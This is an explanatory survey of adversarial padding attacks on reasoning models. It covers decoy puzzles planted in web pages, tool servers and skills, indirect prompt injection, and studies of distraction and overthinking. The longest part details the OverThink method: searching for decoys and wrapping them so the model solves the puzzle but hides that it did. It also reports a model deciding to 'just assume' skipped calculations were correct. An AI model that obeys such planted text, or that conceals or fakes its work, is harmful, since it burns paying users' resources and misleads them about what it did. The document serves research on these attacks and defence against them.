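# Adversarial padding attacks on reasoning models

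## What adversarial padding is and who can use it

Adversarial padding is ordinary-looking text, unrelated to the task, placed where a reasoning model will read it. It is meant to make the model do far more reasoning than the task needs, or lose track of the task. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. "Adversarial padding" is an umbrella term for overlapping attacks that researchers call by half a dozen names. Most of the research dates from 2025 and 2026.

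Suppose a user asks an assistant which of two dishwashers a review page recommends. The page is genuine, but anyone can comment on it, and a stranger has posted a long number puzzle under the review with an invitation to solve it. The assistant fetches the page, including the comments, and gives it to the model with the question. The model works through the puzzle, then answers the question correctly. The user notices only a delay, but the company behind the assistant pays for thousands of extra tokens, the word pieces that models read and write. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) studied essentially this arrangement in *OverThink* and observed that such puzzles look like ordinary web clutter to a human reader.

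### What the stranger relies on

The attacker needs no access to the model or to the assistant. The attack works because reasoning costs money even when nobody sees it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers who use GPT-5.5 and related models, a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on how complex the problem is. The developer never receives these tokens, but they take up room in the context window (the most text a model can handle at once) and OpenAI bills them as output. The developer does receive a count of them, which in the guide's example is 1,024 of a response's 1,186 output tokens. If a request reaches its token limit while the model is still reasoning, the developer can pay and get no visible answer.

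Anthropic bills the same way, charging for the full reasoning even though developers don't see it. *Thinking*, its documentation for reasoning in Claude models, explains that any reasoning text a developer sees is a summary written by a separate model, and that many recent models return no reasoning text by default. Several current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, have no setting that turns reasoning off.

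The stranger also needs a way to put text into the context, which is everything the model reads before it responds, including the operator's instructions, the user's question, retrieved documents and tool results. The application combines all of this into one input, and models do not reliably distinguish material they should only read from instructions they should follow. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named the resulting weakness indirect prompt injection. An attacker exploits it by planting instructions in material that a model will read on someone else's behalf. They listed many ways to do this, such as writing on a public page and pushing it up the search rankings, sending an email that an assistant will process, or putting text on a website that visitors copy and paste into a chatbot. The text need not be visible to people. In their tests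 on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, the instructions were in comments in the page's source code, which a browser does not display.

One of those tests was a precursor to adversarial padding. The planted text told Bing Chat to carry out time-consuming tasks in the background before answering, and the assistant often timed out without answering. This showed that a stranger's text could use up a model's time. Greshake and colleagues reported the result only qualitatively, without a success rate, and Bing Chat ran on a version of GPT-4 that predates reasoning models.

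Such text can enter an agent's context at more points. An agent is a model that works in a loop. The model writes a request for a tool, such as a web search, and a program runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the context again and either calls another tool or gives its final answer. It can reason between any two calls. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Whoever runs the tool server writes both the tool descriptions and the results that the model reads.

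Some agents also load skills, written procedures that third parties publish and users install. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) examines one such agent, OpenClaw. The text of every enabled skill enters the model's instructions on every call, whether or not the agent uses the skill. Old tool results also stay in the session, and the model processes them again at each turn. In a ten-turn task, the model therefore processes a passage nine times if it is in the context from the second turn onward.

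### Terms in use

A decoy problem is an unrelated, laborious problem that an attacker plants so that the model spends tokens solving it, like the number puzzle under the dishwasher review. A distractor task is an unrelated task that the model does instead of its own task, or that makes it do its own task worse. A trigger is a single irrelevant sentence that raises error rates or response length on many different questions. A slowdown attack adds reasoning tokens and delay but leaves the answer correct.

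Overthinking is reasoning that continues well past what the task needs, and it can happen without an attacker. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which reasoning models produced long, repetitive reasoning about sums as simple as 2+3. The survey divides the field into overthinking, where the extra text stays on the task and the model stops normally, and "unbounded drift", where the model strays from the task, fails to stop in good time, or both. Decoy problems fit this division badly, because a model that solves a decoy has left its task but stops when the decoy is solved. The survey still classifies the decoy attack of Kumar and colleagues as overthinking.

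Other authors name these attacks after their effect or their target. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "latency attack" for anything that makes a neural network slower or more expensive to run, and gives "sponge attack", "slowdown attack" and "efficiency-degradation attack" as other names for the same family. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) uses "overthinking attacks", and in that paper the attacker places words in the scene, which reach the robot's model through its camera. The term "reasoning distraction" comes from *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Researchers who work on agents tend to use "resource amplification" or "resource exhaustion".

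The usual measure is the amplification factor, the number of tokens used under attack divided by the number used without it. A decoy that takes a response from 500 reasoning tokens to 10,000 has a factor of 20. Gu and colleagues caution that the comparison should hold the model, its settings and the kind of task fixed, and that a very large factor may only mean that the baseline was tiny. Going from 50 tokens to 5,000 is a factor of 100, but it adds fewer tokens than going from 5,000 to 20,000, a factor of 4.

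Gu and colleagues define their central mechanism as an input of ordinary size that causes an unusually large amount of internal work. This excludes floods of requests, enormous documents, and problems that are hard in their own right. The usual protections against denial of service count requests and measure their size, so they can let padding through, because a single normal-looking request is enough to cause the extra work.

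### Who writes it, who pays, and for what

The person who writes the padding is often not the one who pays for it, and who pays depends on how the service charges. Kumar and colleagues considered applications that are free or charge a fixed sum, where the operator pays for the extra reasoning. In *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is the user. Someone with one or more flat-rate subscriptions submits short prompts that set off very long reasoning, and the model provider bears nearly all the added cost. This is a borderline case of padding because the prompt contains no legitimate task to pad, but the effect on the model is the same.

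With agents, the owner of the model account usually pays for the extra work. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls only an MCP tool server, which returns the correct result after a long series of needless exchanges. Dong and Lu's attacker publishes a skill that users can install from a public registry with one command, and those who install it pay for the extra work through their accounts. The extra work may also use up a usage quota before the task is finished.

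| Who writes the padding | How it reaches the model | Who pays | What the attacker wants | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user of the service | In the user's own prompt | The model provider | Long reasoning that also slows the service for others | Liu and colleagues |
| The author of a web page, document or email | As retrieved text | The application's operator | Delay with a correct answer | Kumar and colleagues |
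| The author of a web page | As retrieved text | The service, and the user who gets no answer | A failed task | Greshake and colleagues |
| Someone whose text a model has to score | Inside the prompt | Whoever relies on the score | A wrong answer | *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* |
| The operator of a tool server | In tool descriptions and results | The account holder, or the owner of the hardware | High cost with the task completed | Zhou and colleagues |
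| The publisher of a skill | In the skill's text and its tool results | The account holder | High cost or a drained quota, with a correct answer | Dong and Lu |

A correct answer serves the attacker in several of these cases because it gives the user no reason to complain. An attacker who wants a wrong answer needs padding that changes the result without being noticed. The example in the work on distractor injection is a planted instruction that ties a higher score to solving the unrelated task. Kumar and colleagues also mention research in which such distraction weakened the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.

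The positions differ in how much work they require of the attacker. A hostile subscriber has to open accounts and send every prompt. An attacker using a web page writes the padding once, and it can affect every assistant that later visits, but only when a user's question leads the assistant to that page. A request for a story, for example, would not. A tool server has to wait until an agent calls it. Gu and colleagues recommend that researchers report the attacker's expense, separating the one-off work of preparing an attack from the expense of each delivery. They found that most papers report only the victim's expense, which makes it hard to say which row of the table should worry an operator most. None of the tool-server or web-page attacks requires access to the model's internal parameters. Kumar and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both assumed an attacker who can only send inputs and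 observe the outputs.

### From hash tables to reasoning models

The idea of slowing a machine with a small, well-chosen input is older than language models. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) showed how attackers can exploit the fact that many common programs are fast on average but very slow in the worst case. Their main example was the hash table, which uses a number computed from each item to decide which of many buckets to store it in. Ordinary data spreads out across the buckets, and storing *n* items takes time roughly proportional to *n*. If every item lands in the same bucket, the program has to search a growing list each time it adds one, and the total time grows with *n*². This almost never happens with random data, but an attacker who knows the formula can choose items that all land in the same bucket.

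Crosby and Wallach did so against real software. They fed two versions of the programming language Perl strings designed to collide in one of them. The targeted version took almost two hours to process the strings, while the other took two seconds. They also sent crafted packets to Bro, a program that watches networks for intrusions, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem provides. After six minutes Bro was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic. The attacks had less effect on other targets. The web cache Squid took 14.57 minutes to handle hostile requests and 10.55 minutes to handle random ones. One DNS server already stopped processing any list after 100 entries, an early limit similar to the token cap (a fixed limit on the tokens that one request or session may use).

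*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extended the attack to neural networks. A sponge example is an input chosen to maximise a network's energy use and delay while staying the same size as a normal input. In language models, part of the increase comes from how software splits text into tokens. With a common English vocabulary, the sixteen-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but changing one letter makes it seven. More tokens require more computation. A translation model also keeps producing output until it generates an end marker, so an unusual input can lengthen the output too. Some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and some inputs increase energy use by leaving fewer of them to skip.

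Shumailov and colleagues found such inputs through an evolutionary search that didn't require seeing inside the model. They sent candidate inputs, measured the time or energy each one took, and used the results to create the next generation. The inputs often increased language models' energy use and response time about 30-fold, but image models were much less sensitive. On Microsoft Azure's translation service, a 50-character input raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The experiments assumed that the service didn't limit the rate of requests, which makes this kind of repeated testing easier.

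With reasoning models, attackers largely no longer need to search for strange strings. Greshake and colleagues had remarked in 2023 that an attacker could get the effect of a sponge example by telling a model to do something slow. With a reasoning model, even that instruction can be mild, because the model already computes at length when given a hard problem. Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness to the way the length of the reasoning depends on how the model interprets its input. Developers offer the same property as a feature. Anthropic describes a mode in which Claude determines "when and how deeply to think based on the request", and OpenAI notes in its guide that its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. In the dishwasher case, the model treats the stranger's puzzle as part of the request.

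The 2003 remedy does not carry over easily to reasoning models. Crosby and Wallach could blame a poor algorithm and propose replacing it with a family of hash functions whose collisions an attacker cannot predict, with little loss of speed. A reasoning model that uses 20,000 tokens on a hard puzzle may be working as intended, and some users pay for that. Whether the long reasoning is a fault depends on whose puzzle it is, which the model has to work out from the same text that contains the puzzle.

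## Why irrelevant text affects a model's reasoning

A reasoning model has no set length for its reasoning. It generates one token at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token from everything in its context, including what it has written so far. The model reasons until it generates a token that marks the end of its reasoning or reaches a token cap. Any text in the context can make that end marker more or less likely, even if the text is irrelevant to the question.

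In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested whether irrelevant text affects when a model stops reasoning. They took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had almost finished, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text, 26% with 128 tokens of it, and 46% with 16,000 tokens. The reasoning up to the cut was the same each time, so the difference came from the added text.

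This effect works against an attacker who wants long reasoning, because adding text from Shakespeare's plays made the model stop sooner. Newer models also stopped sooner on 400 olympiad-level maths problems. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 28,771 reasoning tokens per problem without the plays and 16,415 with them, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had a smaller drop, from 23,090 tokens to 19,879. Its largest reduction in reasoning tokens, 74%, came on graduate-level science questions that followed an unrelated question in the same chat, where it lost almost no accuracy.

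Irrelevant text does not prolong reasoning just by being long. When Qwen3-32B mentioned the plays at all, it dismissed them in a line. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) placed irrelevant material beside questions from 11 datasets and sorted the pairs by how closely the material resembled the question. The closer the resemblance, the more reasoning tokens the models used and the more often they were wrong. Longer distractors did not produce longer output. The two studies would be consistent if a model quickly drops text that is obviously unrelated but works through text that might be relevant. A puzzle with an invitation to solve it can prolong reasoning without resembling the user's question, because it gives the model another task.

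### Telling the task from its surroundings

One proposed cause is that models separate a task poorly from the text around it. Evidence for this predates reasoning models. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school maths problems that the models of the time could solve. In one problem, a girl needs tickets for fairground rides, and the extra sentence gives the distance her neighbour rides to the bus station. Using many variants of each sentence, they built a test of 58,052 problems called GSM-IC.

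Shi and colleagues tried several ways of prompting two OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-3.5. Neither model ever got more than 18% of its previously solved problems right under every variant. This measure is strict, since each problem had about 580 variants and one miss counted as failure. The models could still solve the problems. When the researchers sampled 20 answers to a problem, at least one was correct in up to 99.7% of cases. Accuracy depended on how many words the irrelevant sentence shared with the problem, but hardly on the size of its numbers. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information helped.

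GSM-NoOp, a test from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), adds clauses to word problems that sound relevant but don't change the calculation. According to Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, these clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and *GSM-Symbolic* concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. Qu and Gomes think that conclusion goes too far. They rebuilt the test, whose data was not public, and examined the internal workings of Llama-3.3-70B as it solved the problems. The model first strips out the story details, then plans the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates. The irrelevant clause disrupts the planning step.

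Qu and Gomes traced the disruption in Llama-3.3-70B to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some of these heads push the model toward the wrong plan, and others push against it. Strengthening the second group recovered 51% of the failures, while disabling either group on ordinary problems made accuracy collapse. This is the firmest causal evidence for poor separation, because the errors changed when Qu and Gomes changed the suspected mechanism. But Llama-3.3-70B is not a reasoning model, and the experiment explains wrong plans, not long reasoning. It may not fully explain wrong answers either. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that irrelevant text harms both the choice of steps and the arithmetic. In their tests, training on problems with strong distractors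 helped, even on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

For reasoning models, the evidence is mostly correlational. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking paid much more attention to distractors in the answers it got wrong. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compares models that reason about images with their base models. The reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant parts of the picture more often, and did so more often in wrong answers. Writing out the reasoning may be part of the problem, because once a model has written down an irrelevant detail, everything it writes afterwards depends partly on that detail.

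The loss of accuracy varies widely. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document beside the question, and to 48.0 when a language model had written the distractor to suit the question. The paper's headline drop of 80% is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Much of that drop comes from the use of the harmonic mean, which one score near zero pulls down sharply. An ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls by about 45%.

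### Solving whatever appears

A different explanation is the way models are trained. Developers commonly reward a reasoning model for reaching the correct final answer. If nearly every training problem has an answer, training doesn't reward the model for learning when not to attempt a problem.

*DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) measured the habit that such training might produce. The benchmark, whose name stands for "Don't Reason", has 150 prompts that call for a short reply and little or no reasoning. The table gives the share of prompts answered correctly within 1,000 tokens for two of the eight models. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, served as the baseline. The last column is for prompts with added guidance, such as advice to abstain when a question has no answer.

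| Category | Prompts | What the prompt contains | Correct response | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary reference | 25 | A mention of a document that does not exist | Point out that it is missing | 72% | 0% | 100% |
| Indifferent | 25 | A scenario with a distracting problem or an ambiguity | Respond only to what the prompt asks | 84% | 4% | 4% |
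| Math | 25 | A simple calculation with a flaw in it | Point out the flaw | 16% | 0% | 76% |
| Redundant | 25 | A convoluted question full of needless detail | Say that it needs no answer | 100% | 0% | 76% |
| Unanswerable | 50 | A question without the facts needed to answer it | Say that it has no answer | 42% | 0% | 20% |

The reasoning models generated up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o without guidance, and 2 to 20 times as many with it. The often-quoted "70 times longer than necessary" therefore treats GPT-4o's length as necessary, although GPT-4o got most of the maths prompts wrong. A zero in the table can also mean that DeepSeek-R1 had not finished by 1,000 tokens. With guidance and no limit on length, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini were more accurate on average than GPT-4o.

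The "indifferent" prompts come closest to adversarial padding. One of them describes a friend's struggle to model how a black hole bends light, then asks how things are going. A good reply briefly acknowledges the friend's problem and answers the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, scored 80% on this category without guidance about unanswerable questions and 4% with it. GPT-4o fell from 84% to 8%. In the case that Bamgbose and colleagues examined, the guidance led both models to skip the friendly question at the end.

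DNR Bench shows that such prompts exist, but not how often people write them. Bamgbose and colleagues tested their first prompts on several models to see which ones caused failures, then had GPT-4o write similar ones. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers, and its marks agreed with the researchers' about 85% of the time on a sample of human replies. The models are also old now, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, which adjusts its effort to the difficulty of the problem, still used about ten times as many tokens as GPT-4o.

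The large gains from a few lines of guidance suggest that the models can often recognise a problem they should leave alone, but try to solve it anyway. This is limited evidence for the training explanation, because the benchmark compares finished models that differ in much more than their rewards. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test, using trivial questions written in the style of famous puzzles. One gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models recognised the birthday paradox and applied its elaborate solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers set its reasoning effort and added more irrelevant text, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. A learned response to familiar problems would produce this pattern, unlike a general susceptibility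 to irrelevant text.

Lee and colleagues came closest to testing the cause experimentally, by changing the reward used in training. Rewarding Qwen3-4B only for correct answers raised its score with random documents present from 35.7 to 38.1. Also rewarding it for identifying the useful information raised the score to 55.5. With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two rewards gave 46.2 and 47.6, so the choice of reward seems to matter much less for some models.

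### Reopening settled steps

Self-checking catches mistakes, but it can also keep a model working on something it has already settled. In one DNR Bench prompt, the quantities in a recipe contradict each other. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B identified the contradiction early, then generated more than 29,000 tokens trying to resolve it. When given guidance to avoid such traps, it answered correctly within 2,760 tokens. On an unanswerable question about the colour of stage curtains, a smaller model from the same family wrote the same block of guesses 120 times.

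Gema and colleagues saw something similar when they read the models' reasoning. On simple counting questions with distracting details, models considered the easy answer, went back to the distractors and gave a wrong answer. On logic puzzles, models worked through the clues in order in their shortest answers, but in their longest they tried every possible arrangement and second-guessed their deductions.

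Rodionov and colleagues split Qwen3-32B's reasoning at the point where the model first stated a possible answer. With the Shakespeare text in the context, the part before that point was 12.4% shorter and the part after it was 36.1% shorter. The text therefore mainly affected the stage where the model checks and reconsiders. In their experiment with nearly finished reasoning, the share of continuations containing the word "but" fell from 46% to 20%.

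All of this shows irrelevant text suppressing self-checks. The evidence that it can also prolong them comes from reading individual examples, so this is the least tested of the three explanations. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe research on the mechanisms behind overthinking as limited, with partial clues from attention and from tokens that steer a model into longer text. The causes may also work together, since a model that has failed to set an irrelevant puzzle aside has more steps to check.

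### Longer reasoning, lower accuracy

If a distractor has misled a model, more reasoning could correct the mistake or make it worse. Gema and colleagues tested this with questions whose answer was always two, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. They inserted one to five irrelevant items, either statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code, between the description and the question. They varied reasoning length by requesting different amounts of reasoning, and separately by having each model answer a question five times and ranking the answers by length.

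Claude Opus 4 was almost perfectly accurate with little or no reasoning. As it reasoned longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with the code snippets it improved as the researchers raised its reasoning effort.

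DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell most steeply, but only when the model chose its own reasoning length, and the model may reason for longer because it has already made a mistake. Claude Opus 4 is better evidence because it also got worse when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, which makes it more likely that length itself did harm. The effect also depends on the task. Gema and colleagues found that models kept their high accuracy on GSM-IC even with extended reasoning.

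### Does more reasoning protect a model?

Six months earlier, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI had reported nearly the opposite in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They attacked o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much the models reasoned. In the simplest tests, the prompt contained a maths problem and a marked passage that the models were told to ignore. The attacker used the passage to try to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. Some attacks used long lists of examples showing the wrong behaviour. Others used a second model, which had up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. In many of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more.

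The same happened when the researchers planted instructions in a web page that the model had to consult. They also had 40 people attack o1-preview who did not know how much it was reasoning. Attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to make it break a content rule at the lowest of five reasoning levels, and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between all took 15.6 to 16.8 attempts.

Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning helped models resist attacks on average, but not when the rules were ambiguous, because attackers found requests that no rule clearly forbade. Models also sometimes got stuck in long, unproductive reasoning, which the researchers called "nerd sniping". At all but the lowest level of reasoning, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical ones. This doesn't show that the long reasoning caused the failures, since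 a confusing attack could cause both. However, the researchers noted that an attacker could induce such reasoning deliberately, and their automated attacker sometimes discovered distraction as a tactic on its own.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*. They cut the reasoning off at a set token budget, or added the word "Wait" if a model tried to stop early. The prompts told the models not to follow instructions in the supplied data. QwQ-32B correctly ignored about 35% of the planted instructions with a budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000, which agrees with OpenAI's result.

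The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues checked only the reasoning, not the final answer, for the planted material. By that measure, the robustness of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell from about 90% to below 20% over the same range. Part of their explanation is that a longer text has more chances to include a harmful token. If every token has at least a small probability *p* of being harmful, the probability that at least one of *L* tokens is harmful is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^L. If *p* is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real models don't have a constant *p*, but the probability of at least one harmful token cannot fall as the text gets longer.

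Wu and colleagues consider this less worrying for planted instructions, because an attacker usually wants to change the final answer. That reason mostly doesn't apply to adversarial padding, where the attacker may want only to affect the reasoning. However, their measure does not show how many tokens a model spent on the planted task. In their simulations of models that can call tools while reasoning, longer reasoning led to more unsafe calls, and one model's robustness fell from 100% to about 87%.

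McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, asked why extra reasoning had done so little against doctored images. On one set of these images, attacks on an o1 model with vision succeeded 46% of the time, and the most reasoning lowered that only to 39%. They propose that more computation helps only if a model can already follow instructions on the attacked input. In their tests, telling a model to ignore the text in an image protected it substantially if it had a lot of training on doctored images, but not at all if it had none. This limit probably matters less for padding, which is ordinary text that a model can read well.

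The results conflict less than they appear to. Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for resisting an attack: the model can tell the parts of its context apart, there is a rule about what to do, the model knows the rule, and it applies the rule to unfamiliar cases. They claim that more reasoning helps only with the last. Their maths prompts marked the untrusted passage and included an instruction to ignore it, and the prompts used by Wu and colleagues carried a similar warning. Gema and colleagues left the model to work out which sentences mattered, and in their tests more reasoning often hurt. An assistant that reads a web page must also work out which sentences matter, unless its operator has labelled the page as untrusted.

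Even where more reasoning protects the answer, it doesn't necessarily protect against a slowdown attack. A model that uses 20,000 tokens on a planted puzzle and then answers the user correctly counts as robust by OpenAI's measure. A larger reasoning budget may make the correct answer more likely, but it also raises the maximum number of tokens the model can use on a single puzzle.

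## Decoy problems hidden in retrieved text

The best-documented slowdown attack is Kumar and colleagues' OverThink, which uses decoys like the one in the dishwasher example. They have since added newer models, images and coding agents to the paper.

The attacker's aim can be written in symbols. Let *q* be the user's question, *z* the genuine text that the application retrieves, and *d* the decoy. Let *R*(*q*, *z*) be the number of reasoning tokens the model uses when it gets the question with that text. The number varies from run to run even if the input stays the same, so the attacker works with its average, the expected value *E*. The task is to choose *d* so as to

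maximise *E*[*R*(*q*, *z* + *d*)]

under two conditions. The model's answer with the decoy must be the same in substance as its answer without it. And no filter that screens the retrieved text may react, or the decoy will never reach the model. The attacker usually doesn't know *q* and needs a decoy that works with whatever question brings up the page.

### Building a decoy

The attacker chooses a type of problem, searches for versions that take more reasoning to solve, gives the model a reason to solve the problem without mentioning it in its answer, and places the resulting text in a source the model may retrieve.

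How hard a decoy problem is for people is a poor guide to how long a model will reason about it. Kumar and colleagues measured an average of about 21,000 reasoning tokens for Sudoku puzzles and about 8,900 for problems from the 2024 mathematical olympiad. They think a model uses the most tokens on long tasks with many small steps that it can check. In a Sudoku, the model can check each number against the rules, and when it finds a broken rule, it goes back and tries something else. On an olympiad problem, it often can't tell whether a step is right, so it has little indication of when to go back.

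This hypothesis fits the evidence that self-checking can prolong a model's reasoning, but so does a simpler explanation. A Sudoku has dozens of empty cells, so a model that writes out its work needs a lot of text to fill them even if it never backtracks. Either cause could explain the difference between the two averages.

Most of the experiments used another decoy, a textbook exercise about a Markov decision process (MDP), a simple model of decision-making in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. The exercise lists a few short journeys and asks how much reward each state tends to lead to, which takes a lot of simple arithmetic. Making the exercise bigger does not always help the attacker. When one version asked for the problem to be solved by several methods, the model wrote that it would skip the detailed calculations and "just assume we've done it correctly".

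Two problems of the same type can make a model use very different numbers of tokens, so the attacker has to test candidates. A slowdown attacker has no target output to measure progress against, as someone trying to elicit a forbidden sentence would, and learns only how many tokens each attempt used. This signal is noisy and costs money to collect. Kumar and colleagues therefore treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each decoy is a machine and each call to the model is a pull. The attacker divides a limited number of pulls between decoys that have done well and new ones, which a second language model writes using earlier decoys as examples.

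The search mattered less than the text around the puzzle. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions, reasoning tokens rose by a factor of 9.7 with the standard wrapping text but no search, 1.47 with the search but no wrapping text, and 18.1 with both.

The text wrapped around the decoy puzzle must keep the model from reporting the solution, as it normally would, because that would reveal the attack. But a model told to solve the puzzle and hide the result, without being told why, tends to ignore the puzzle. The researchers instead had the solution determine a trivial feature of the answer, such as one extra word, and gave the model a plausible reason for doing this.

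Whether the attack worked depended on small changes in wording. In one test, the user asked who had committed the murder in a story. With one wording, the model flagged the decoy problem as inappropriate and as a possible attempt to make it do something unusual, then answered from the story alone. With another, it flagged the prompt as strange but completed the whole decoy problem before naming the same suspect.

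### Generic decoys and decoys woven into the page

An attacker can write a generic decoy once, without knowing the page or the question, and insert it into any page with a statement that the reader must solve it before using the rest of the text. Such a decoy is easy to spread but also easy to recognise, since an exercise about rewards and states has no obvious place in an article about Mars.

A woven decoy is written to fit one page. For the Mars article, Kumar and colleagues presented the exercise as a landing simulation and made the answer to any question about landings depend on its result. A filter that removes such a decoy may also remove facts the user needs. Woven decoys take more work per page, so they suit pages that are retrieved for many users' questions.

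In the researchers' example, the user asks what year the first human landed on Mars. The model used 384 reasoning tokens with the clean article, 5,888 with the woven decoy and 10,624 with the generic one. All three answers correctly stated that nobody has landed there.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that generic decoys are the stronger kind, but their evidence for this is thin. They attribute their highest factor on FreshQA, 27.7, to a generic decoy when they discuss the Mars example, but to a woven decoy when they summarize the GPT-5 results. The February 2026 version compares the attack variants on only five items per dataset, though a later version gives the number of items as fifty. Some of the February version's multipliers for DeepSeek-R1 also do not match the token counts beside them.

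The same caution applies to their comparison with other attacks. On o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, OverThink raised the average from 920 reasoning tokens to 13,500, while none of three other methods raised it above 1,610. The accuracy figures in this comparison are all 60%, 80% or 100%, which is consistent with a test of only five items. One of the other methods, Liu and colleagues' ReasoningBomb, was not designed for text hidden in a document.

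### The test on nine models

Kumar and colleagues also ran a larger test with a generic MDP decoy on nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. They used 100 questions from FreshQA, 100 from SQuAD and 150 from MuSR. They chose FreshQA questions whose answers seldom change, and these came with long Wikipedia articles. SQuAD pairs questions with short Wikipedia passages. MuSR has invented stories of several hundred words, with three tasks: identify a murderer, work out where a character would look for an object, or assign people to jobs. The stories matter because a model may already know the answers to the Wikipedia questions and not need the text.

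The researchers put the decoy directly into the text that accompanied each question, so their results show what happens once a model reads a poisoned page, but not how often a search would return that page. *CODE* (2026), which presents a rival attack, criticises such decoys for having no connection to the retrieval step.

The table gives the results for o1 and GPT-5.

| Task | Model | Reasoning tokens without decoy | With decoy | Added tokens | Factor | Accuracy without and with decoy |
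|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 6,580 | 13 | 91%, 95% |
| FreshQA | GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 3,050 | 6 | 84%, 80% |
| SQuAD | o1 | 160 | 7,440 | 7,280 | 46 | 100%, 100% |
| SQuAD | GPT-5 | 150 | 2,940 | 2,790 | 20 | 100%, 99% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | o1 | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6,410 | 6 | 74%, 72% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | GPT-5 | 1,030 | 5,770 | 4,740 | 6 | 80%, 74% |
| MuSR, object placement | o1 | 720 | 7,320 | 6,600 | 10 | 34%, 30% |
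| MuSR, object placement | GPT-5 | 590 | 4,280 | 3,690 | 7 | 60%, 58% |
| MuSR, team allocation | o1 | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6,360 | 6 | 56%, 64% |
| MuSR, team allocation | GPT-5 | 1,140 | 6,180 | 5,040 | 5 | 42%, 40% |

Grok had the largest increases, between about 9,500 and 11,300 tokens, although its MuSR prompts also grew far more than the other models' prompts. Gemini 2.5 added between 4,300 and 6,000 tokens, and Claude 3.7 between 1,100 and 2,700. DeepSeek-R1 added about 2,600 on FreshQA and 4,200 on SQuAD, but only 160 to 330 on the MuSR tasks, where the attack almost failed.

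The decoys largely met the condition that the answer stay the same. A language model compared each answer with the reference, and people corrected its errors. For the eight models other than Mistral's, accuracy fell in 27 of the 40 comparisons, rose in 8 and did not change in 5. On average, it fell by about two percentage points. The largest drop was from 80% to 66%, for Claude 3.7 on the murder mysteries. With so few stories per task, a difference of that size could be partly chance, but the general direction suggests that the decoy lowers accuracy slightly.

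Kumar and colleagues also scored whether each answer kept to the user's question. An answer got full marks if it contained only relevant claims, half if it mixed in claims about the decoy, and none if it was entirely about the decoy. o1 and GPT-5 scored 100% on every task, while DeepSeek-R1 fell to 93% on the murder mysteries. An answer with a stray "true" at the end of a sentence can still get full marks, because the word is not a claim about the decoy, but an attentive reader might wonder why it is there.

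### Multipliers and added tokens

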